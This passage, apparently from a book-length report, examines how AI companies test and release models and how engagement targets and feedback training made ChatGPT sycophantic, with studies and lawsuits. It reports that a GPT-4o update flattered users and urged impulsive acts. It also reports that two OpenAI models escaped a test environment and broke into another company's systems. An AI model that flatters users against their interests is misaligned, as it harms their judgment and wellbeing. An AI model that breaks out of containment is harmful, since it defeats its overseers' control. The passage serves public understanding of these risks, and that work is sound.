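OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out one such procedure. It covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that might cause such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt the work until it has specified them.

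The first tests are automated. For biological weapons, a program gives the model questions that specialists have written about the laboratory work, then compares its score with a threshold that OpenAI set in advance. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out how much it could help someone who got around its safeguards. If the result is worrying or unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", in which experts spend longer trying to misuse the model, or run laboratory studies.

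Outsiders sometimes help test models, and OpenAI has given them early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in training. American and British government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its December 2024 release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. But OpenAI decides when to ask for such help. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet new legal duties, says only that the company "may solicit" advice from outside experts.

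Passing a safety test means only that the testers did not find a dangerous ability with the tools and time they had. In the same document, OpenAI treats a one-time test as showing the minimum a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and in September 2024 it gained the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. The testers have no veto. The framework specifies which tests they must run but not how many days they get, so whoever sets the launch date largely decides how long testing lasts.

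For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish what it tested and why it went ahead, though it may summarize or redact the results. It usually does this in a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests and known risks.

A model can pass all of this and still harm people in the ways that worried Google's and Microsoft's reviewers in 2023. The framework covers catastrophic harms, which don't include emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying it would handle the subject through usage rules and separate research.

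### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's first big chance to apply an earlier version of these rules was GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three anonymous sources.

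OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

He said he had agreed with the company's leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fallback was a serious precaution that could have protected users from a bad model, and it also protected the launch date. But it depended on someone recognizing a bad result quickly, and the team had already warned the Safety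 Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the scores.

There is no sign that the hurried tests missed a catastrophic danger. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and OpenAI rated it no higher than medium risk in any category. But safety tests are easier to rush when everyone expects the model to pass.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI days after the launch. He had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than existing models. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

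Leike's complaint went beyond a single launch. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered the share it had publicly promised for this work. Leike knew the company from the inside and gave up a senior job, but he was also a party to the dispute over resources and joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic later that month. His statement is good evidence that a senior safety leader had lost confidence in the company, but it doesn't show what went wrong in any particular test.

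### From months to days

On 10 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. Eight employees and outside testers had spoken to the newspaper, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They said that testers had six months for GPT-4 and found concerning abilities only after two months. For o3, a much more capable model that OpenAI released later in April, some testers had less than a week. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless", and the sources blamed competition for it.

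The Financial Times also reported on how OpenAI tested its models, as summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had committed to testing models after giving them extra training in dangerous subjects such as virology, to see how far someone determined to misuse them could get. It had reportedly done this only with older, weaker models. Testers also often worked on earlier checkpoints instead of the version released to the public, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

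Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It added that no common standard required the extra training.

This reply is partly right. The number of days is a poor measure of testing, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. A count of the last days before launch also leaves out time spent testing checkpoints. For a modest update to a familiar model, a few days of automated tests may well be enough.

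But automated tests look for dangers that someone has already thought of. OpenAI's framework treats them as proxies and relies on deep dives by experts, which take time, to validate them. If testers exploring a new model by hand need 60 days on average to find a hidden dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking, they have an 11 percent chance of finding it in seven days and a 95 percent chance in 180. To have a 95 percent chance in seven days, they would have to work about 26 times as fast. The 60 days come from a single report about GPT-4, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much human work automation would have to replace.

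The reply about checkpoints holds only if the last stage of training changes little, which is not always true. Two weeks after the Financial Times report, an update to GPT-4o made the chatbot so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. To check this for each model, a company can run the same tests on the checkpoint and the final version and publish both sets of results.

### Late and missing system cards

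Outsiders can judge such arguments only if companies publish what they tested. In 2024 and 2025, companies released several important products before publishing the safety reports for them.

| Product | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
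| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | n/a |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google and OpenAI gave different reasons for releasing models without safety reports. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release and that Google had already tested it for safety. Yet Google opened the model to users of its free app within a week. OpenAI first released deep research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, only to its highest-paying subscribers, and published its safety report, called a system card, when it gave more people access. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so didn't need its own system card.

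xAI published nothing about Grok 4's safety tests at launch. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, wrote that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but he did not give the results. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He worked for a competitor, one that had itself released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier.

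When a company publishes its safety report several weeks after a model's release, outsiders cannot tell in the meantime whether it skipped the tests. Those are often the weeks in which a product gains users fastest. Since January 2026, California law has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a report on each new model no later than its release.

### Normalization of deviance

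In 2024 OpenAI's spokesperson told the Post that the company would allow more time for testing in future. Nine months later its testers were complaining of even shorter deadlines. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she explained how exceptions like this can become routine.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analyzed the damage and judged it acceptable. More flights came back with eroded rings, and each safe return made it easier to approve the next launch.

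On the night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing. They could not prove that the cold would make the seals fail. Managers at NASA and Thiokol overruled them, and seven astronauts died 73 seconds after liftoff. Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed their procedures and sincerely believed that the launch was safe. She called the process behind this belief the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because no disaster has followed.

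The managers relied on the shuttle's record of 24 flights without losing a crew, which was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if each flight had carried a one-in-twenty risk of disaster, there would have been about a 29 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29).

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are going through the same process as NASA did. The paper first discusses the burden of proof. NASA engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 those who urged caution had to show that it was unsafe. GPT-4o's launch fits this description fairly well, because the launch date was fixed whatever the tests found, and only the version to be released could change.

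Barkett and colleagues also object to companies that treat benchmark scores, the results of standardized tests, as proof of safety. Each time a model passes and then causes no visible disaster, this seems to confirm that the model is safe and the test works. METR notes that xAI's safety policy relies on numerical benchmarks more heavily than most. Even a well-intentioned measure can miss harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chose patients for extra medical care. Its developers were worried about racial bias, but they used past spending as a measure of illness. Black patients had received less care than other patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs.

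A third part of the argument is that some warnings never reach the people who decide. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate groups with different goals, and Barkett and colleagues cite researchers' public resignations as a sign that concerns get lost between them. In a possible example at Google, the director who edited the reviewers' document on Bard reportedly removed their advice against releasing it, though the director disputes that account. At OpenAI in 2024, by contrast, leaders knew in April that the testing would be tight and kept the launch date.

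AI companies' safety frameworks have been compared with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis for the regulator. AI companies likewise write their own rules, run the tests and judge the results.

The analogy has weaknesses, and Barkett and colleagues admit several. An engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but nobody can measure a model's tendency to deceive in the same way. AI companies, unlike NASA, employ many people who study exactly these risks. Most seriously, the full evidence for normalization appears only after a disaster. Until then, organizations that are learning under difficult conditions would also be expected to revise their safety rules and lose researchers. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether rules change in response to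 new safety findings, which would point to learning, or loosen after a rival's launch, which would point to normalization. They have not yet carried out that test.

The word "deviance" is also harder to apply to AI developers than to NASA. NASA's managers came to disregard a clear specification, but AI developers have few settled standards, so it is often unclear what they are deviating from. The comparison works best where a company has broken its own stated practice, as OpenAI seems to have done when it cut testing after promising more time. Even then, *Challenger* can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous accidents, which don't show how many organizations cut similar corners and never had an accident.

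### The ethics suppression study

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looks for a similar pattern across companies. He uses "ethics suppression" to describe companies whose ethics reviews and committees remain in place but lose their influence over decisions. Such a company's commitment to ethics can be sincere, unlike in ethics washing, where a company adopts ethical language mainly for show.

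Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company policies, executives' statements, journalism and academic work. He sorted the evidence by hand under five headings: formal ethics bodies, their authority, competitive pressure, staff's ability to escalate concerns, and the outcome. He found visible ethics structures at all four companies, but concluded that they were often only advisory when competition was intense.

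Frimpong found that responsibility for ethics at Google was spread across so many departments that disputes were hard to resolve. At OpenAI, the urgency to release products left less room for delay or dissent. Meta's safeguards tended to respond to problems after a release instead of preventing them. Microsoft had the most developed review system and the least visible conflict, but he still considers it exposed to the same pressure.

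The Microsoft case shows the limits of such a study. The theory is hard to refute if public conflict counts as evidence of suppression but the absence of conflict does not count as evidence against it. Frimpong also selected companies with both strong competitive pressure and a record of controversy. Without a company under little pressure for comparison, he cannot show that the pressure caused the loss of influence.

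Public sources also add bias, because a researcher who resigns in protest makes the news, but a reviewer who quietly gets a launch postponed by three weeks usually doesn't. Frimpong acknowledges that he had no interviews or internal records, and that another researcher might have read the same documents differently. His study is more useful for its question than for its answer. A company's ethics board should be judged by what it can delay or forbid, and whether it has ever done so.

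### Who can stop a launch

Kroll and colleagues see weaknesses in AI companies today, including rewards for releases and growth, constant rush, and safety reviews without veto power. They draw on decades of research into accidents, and their main lesson is that safety depends on the whole system of people, machines and incentives, so a model with excellent accuracy scores can still be part of an unsafe system.

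Kroll and colleagues argue that a safety culture needs people whose job is to imagine failure, and that these critics need independence, information and protection from retaliation. It also needs records of the reasons for each decision, and staff who treat near misses as warnings. Above all, the organization has to agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again a week before launch. Kroll and colleagues warn that a company cannot simply install such a culture, since an official critic whom everyone ignores provides only the appearance of scrutiny.

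Kroll and colleagues' best example comes from the web companies themselves. Google and others let engineers set an "error budget" for each service. A service promised to be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up that allowance, the team can hold back new features until the service is stable. Managers can override the rule, but they have to account for it afterwards. So companies used to fast releases already accept delayed launches when the fault is an outage, but outages cost them money directly. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that the pressure will have to come from outside, for example through regulation.

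In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In July, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have crossed the level at which OpenAI's own rules required it to pause development. A check just before launch would have come too late, because the unreleased model did the damage during testing.

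OpenAI then began to hold models back itself. In August it slowed work on a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities, perhaps the first time a leading developer had done so for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that in September OpenAI withheld a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not met the company's safety standards.

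These delays are evidence of change since 2024, when the launch date held despite the testers' doubts, but they are weaker evidence that safety staff have gained power. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that several safety leaders had recently left OpenAI, including Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and said that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. OpenAI chose to wait in August and September, but the 2025 framework lets its leadership overrule safety staff who want to stop a launch, unless the board's committee steps in.

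## How usage targets shape a chatbot's behaviour

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well in the company's tests, and users who tried it before the launch had liked it, which was part of the problem. A company that wants more daily users can make its chatbot more flattering without instructing it to flatter. It collects signs of what people like, such as ratings and return visits, and uses them to train the model or choose between versions of it. If people like flattery, the next version will probably flatter them more. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

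### Training on human feedback

A model that has only learned to predict text is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because web pages often list questions together. Developers therefore train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The model first learns to imitate good replies written by people or other models. It then writes its own replies, and the company rates them with several "reward signals", which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then adjusts the model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones.

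People cannot rate millions of replies by hand, so developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. Raters compare two replies to the same question and choose the better one. After training on many thousands of these comparisons, the reward model can score replies that no rater has seen. In the standard formula, the difference between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If 60 percent of raters prefer a flattering reply to a candid one, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the flattering reply scores about 0.41 higher.

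Training can greatly amplify that small lead. Developers use a parameter, β, to limit how far the model drifts from its earlier behavior, and a higher β keeps it closer. If training runs to its theoretical end point, it multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, a model that once gave both replies equally often will flatter about 98 percent of the time, even though 40 percent of the raters preferred candor.

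The method also made chatbots usable. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that was not. Researchers also knew early that the method could encourage sycophancy. Anthropic built a test for it that same year, and in 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. The fault is harder to spot in personal conversations. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsing the user's beliefs.

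Ordinary users supply much of this feedback without being hired for it. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users two replies to choose between millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Employees called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on it did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but the method accounted for much of the model's appeal to users.

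### A worked example

Suppose a company scores each reply by combining its quality with users' approval:

Score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

The weight w is the importance of approval, from 0 to 1. For example, a user asks whether to quit her job and open a café. A candid reply, which points out that her savings would last four months, has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5. A flattering reply, which praises her courage, has a quality of 0.5 and an approval of 0.9.

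| Weight on approval (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.710 | 0.620 |
| 0.40 | 0.680 | 0.660 |
| 0.45 | 0.665 | 0.680 |
| 0.60 | 0.620 | 0.740 |

The candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w, so the flattering reply wins when 0.7w exceeds 0.3, which happens when w is above about 0.43. A company could raise w from 0.30 to 0.40 without changing which reply wins, but raising it slightly more would make the flattering reply win.

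Testing changes separately can hide this. If three teams each propose adding 0.05 to a w of 0.30, each change alone raises w to 0.35, and the candid reply still wins comfortably. Together, the changes raise w to 0.45. The threshold also falls if flattery slightly sways the quality raters. If they rate the flattering reply's quality at 0.6, it wins at any w above one third.

Giving approval a low weight (w) in training doesn't fully solve the problem, because approval can also influence which version the company releases. If a company trains five versions with a low w and releases the one that brings the most users back the next day, it has still selected for whatever brings them back.

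### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's engineers combined several changes to GPT-4o that each looked like an improvement. They wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

OpenAI put the new version through its usual checks. Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat. Safety tests mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. Experts talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small share of users tried it in an A/B test, which measured their ratings, preferences between replies and usage patterns.

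None of these tests measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and the company had researchers working on emotional reliance. The automated results were good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some of the experts said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch the update anyway.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an older version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

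In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users a choice of personalities. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but it can also reward sycophancy, because someone can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

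The second explanation, on 2 May, was much more candid. OpenAI thought the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the shift worse. It admitted that it had let users' positive reaction outweigh its own experts' doubts, and said "this was the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with personality or honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would also add sycophancy tests, try some updates with volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

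### Version HH

OpenAI did not say which usage patterns had counted in the new version's favor. For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) got an answer from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, had come to OpenAI from consumer technology companies. He said OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Researchers asked why that would matter, since they had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important metric.

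For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that employees called HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user.

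OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The accounts agree on the main decision, and OpenAI had already conceded that users' reactions had outweighed experts' doubts. The Times adds that those reactions included whether users came back daily. Its reporting doesn't establish that return rates alone decided the matter, since users also rated HH's replies more highly.

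OpenAI replied that its aim was "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company wanted to help users reach their goals and paid attention to whether they returned because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

OpenAI quickly rolled back the update, but the version it restored, GG from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to the Times, the company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Some of the conversations behind the later lawsuits over ChatGPT took place in those months.

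In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back more against delusions, though researchers still found it substantially sycophantic when people asked for personal advice. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Unlike xAI's measure of time spent, a count of daily users doesn't depend on how long each visit lasts, so the goal did not directly reward long conversations. But OpenAI set it six months after data on daily return had helped get HH approved, and when its managers thought the safer model was losing them users.

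### Flattery and users' judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how common such flattery is and how it affects people. On average, the 11 models examined approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The study also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

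In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the rest had done. Those who heard approval rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions using those last two measures would have picked the approving one.

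However, Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. Without a neutral chatbot, their experiment can't separate the effect of approval from the effect of criticism. They explain that a neutral version was hard to build because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built one by having a second model remove affirming language from the first one's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. These outcomes differ somewhat from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but the result suggests that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues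 found may have come from the disapproving chatbot.

The strongest evidence against the fear that flattery makes decisions worse comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or where the stock market would go. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot, before making their final choice.

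The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic: it gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. The chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The extra-sycophantic version brought people together less, though it did not drive them apart compared with having no chatbot.

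Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn something from the advice and allow for its slant. Consistent with that explanation, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who rarely used it. Learning this way should work best where a chatbot has facts to offer, as in a question about investments. In a quarrel, the chatbot gets only one side's account, and much of what it could add is the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention that person.

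### Reliance over weeks

OpenAI began studying its users' emotional attachment before the April update. With the MIT Media Lab, it ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025).

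These assignments mattered less than how long people used the chatbot. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. People who spent more time on it were lonelier at the end, after allowing for how lonely they had been at the start. They also saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. The associations were small. The coefficient on daily time was 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5).

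The trial did not randomize how long people used ChatGPT, so it can't show that heavy use made them lonely. Someone whose marriage was breaking up that month, for example, may have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for the same reason. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight average fall in loneliness over the four weeks may have had other causes, such as the season. But a company that used return visits as a sign of success should still have been worried that heavier use was associated with worse outcomes in this group.

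Ibrahim and colleagues provide better evidence about cause because they randomized the chatbot's manner. They assigned 1,364 people either to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in twelve sessions over three weeks, or to have no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people given the sycophantic chatbot came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring AI over friends and family for advice. They were also less satisfied with their contact with other people, scoring 5.51 against the neutral group's 5.70.

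Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the group with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than one from the group with the sycophantic chatbot about 56 percent of the time, against 50 percent if flattery had no effect. The group with the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with others than the neutral group did, and felt no less understood by them. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so everyday use might have a weaker effect. They point out that a small average shift could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. It is unknown whether the shift grows, levels off or fades after three weeks.

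### Whether coming back shows usefulness

OpenAI's defense of return visits makes intuitive sense, since people are more likely to keep using a good dictionary than a bad one. A company that ignored its users' habits would have to rely on the taste of its own staff, who are not typical users. Because subscribers can cancel, the company also has a reason to stay useful to them over months. Fortune (2025) reported that when competition from Google became threatening in December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

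There is evidence that users react badly to too much flattery. The public turned against HH within two days. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again (a difference near the limit of what the study could detect). They also sent standard questions to 102 other models from 17 companies and saw no trend toward more sycophancy over time.

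However, their ordinary chatbot was already about as sycophantic as the average model on the market. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The two findings are consistent if people enjoy a fair amount of agreement but dislike too much. Competition would then keep companies from releasing another HH, but also discourage them from making a chatbot much more candid than people find pleasant.

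A company that measures success by return visits can end up rewarding the worse answer. A man who asks about a rash may not need the chatbot again that week if it clearly tells him to see a doctor, but he may come back every evening, and so raise the daily usage count, if it gives him vague reassurance. To tell usefulness from dependence, a company would have to ask whether people had solved the problem they came with.

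Loyalty to GPT-4o is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI brought the model back once after users protested, then announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day, perhaps 100,000 people, according to Fortune (2026), and many of them objected that its successor was cold. Their preference deserves some respect because they knew both models, but we would expect the same preference from people who had come to depend on GPT-4o.

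A company might end up with a sycophantic model even if it has no interest in pleasing anyone. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model of a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised. Users don't know how reliable the chatbot is, so they check some answers. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to shade some answers toward what users already believe. Subscription revenue therefore depends on the quality customers can see, and they rarely check answers they agree with.

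### Advertising and personal agents

A subscriber pays the same amount however much she uses the chatbot, and every reply uses the company's computing power. The company therefore wants her to keep subscribing but gains nothing directly from longer conversations. With advertising, it can gain directly from them. Altman had called ads a "last resort", but in 2026 OpenAI began testing them on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, its cheapest subscription, saying they would help pay for wide access. OpenAI says free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day. The more expensive subscriptions have no ads.

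The strength of the new incentive depends on what advertisers pay for. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reported that in March a leaked sales document offered a thousand views for as little as $15, a quarter of the price at launch. At that price a view brings in 1.5 cents, and a free user would have to see about 44 ads a day to bring in as much as a $20 monthly subscription. More conversation means more views, so OpenAI, like a social network, gains when users spend more time on ChatGPT.

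OpenAI now also sells ads by the click, and its help page on ads describes an option for advertisers who want users to make purchases or take other actions. Under such pricing, a long conversation without a click earns nothing, so the company has less reason to prolong it and more reason to influence what the user does next. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model that a company had trained to produce advertising revenue. This is a warning about what OpenAI might do, and the company says it has guarded against that risk. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI ranks user trust first and revenue last in its advertising decisions. That ranking will be easiest to keep while advertising is a small part of OpenAI's income.

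Personal agents, which act for a user through her email or shopping accounts, could improve companies' incentives. If an agent takes one minute to book a flight that used to take her an hour, she spends less time with the product because it works well, and a company funded by subscriptions can accept that. But an agent also has to remember a lot about its user. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a two-week study of 38 people that examined whether models with this knowledge agree more readily and mirror the user's values. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

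There is still little evidence on agents, and much will depend on who pays for them. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was exploring ads that lead to a purchase inside the conversation. If a user asks an assistant with such ads whether she needs a new laptop, the company may make money if the assistant agreeably says yes and she buys one.

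## Harms to users, especially children and people in distress

The experiments on flattery measured small average shifts in volunteers' attitudes. The lawsuits against chatbot companies concern rarer and much more serious events, mainly suicides and delusions. None of the cases described here has reached a verdict, and most of what the public knows about them comes from one side's court papers.

The people suing mainly accuse companies of releasing chatbots before testing them properly and of designing them to keep people talking. These accusations call for different remedies, since a company could test a chatbot for a year and still design it for engagement.

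| Case | Alleged haste | Alleged design for engagement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, October 2024 | Founders launched what Google had thought too risky | Characters that made a child emotionally dependent | Settled January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI, August 2025 | One week of safety tests for GPT-4o | Memory, flattery and imitated empathy | Pending in San Francisco |
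| Later private suits against OpenAI | Much the same | Much the same | Mostly joined with Raine; 33 cases by December 2026 |
| Florida, June 2026, and eight more states, October 2026 | Quick releases with too little testing | Sycophancy and imitated emotion | Pending in nine state courts |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

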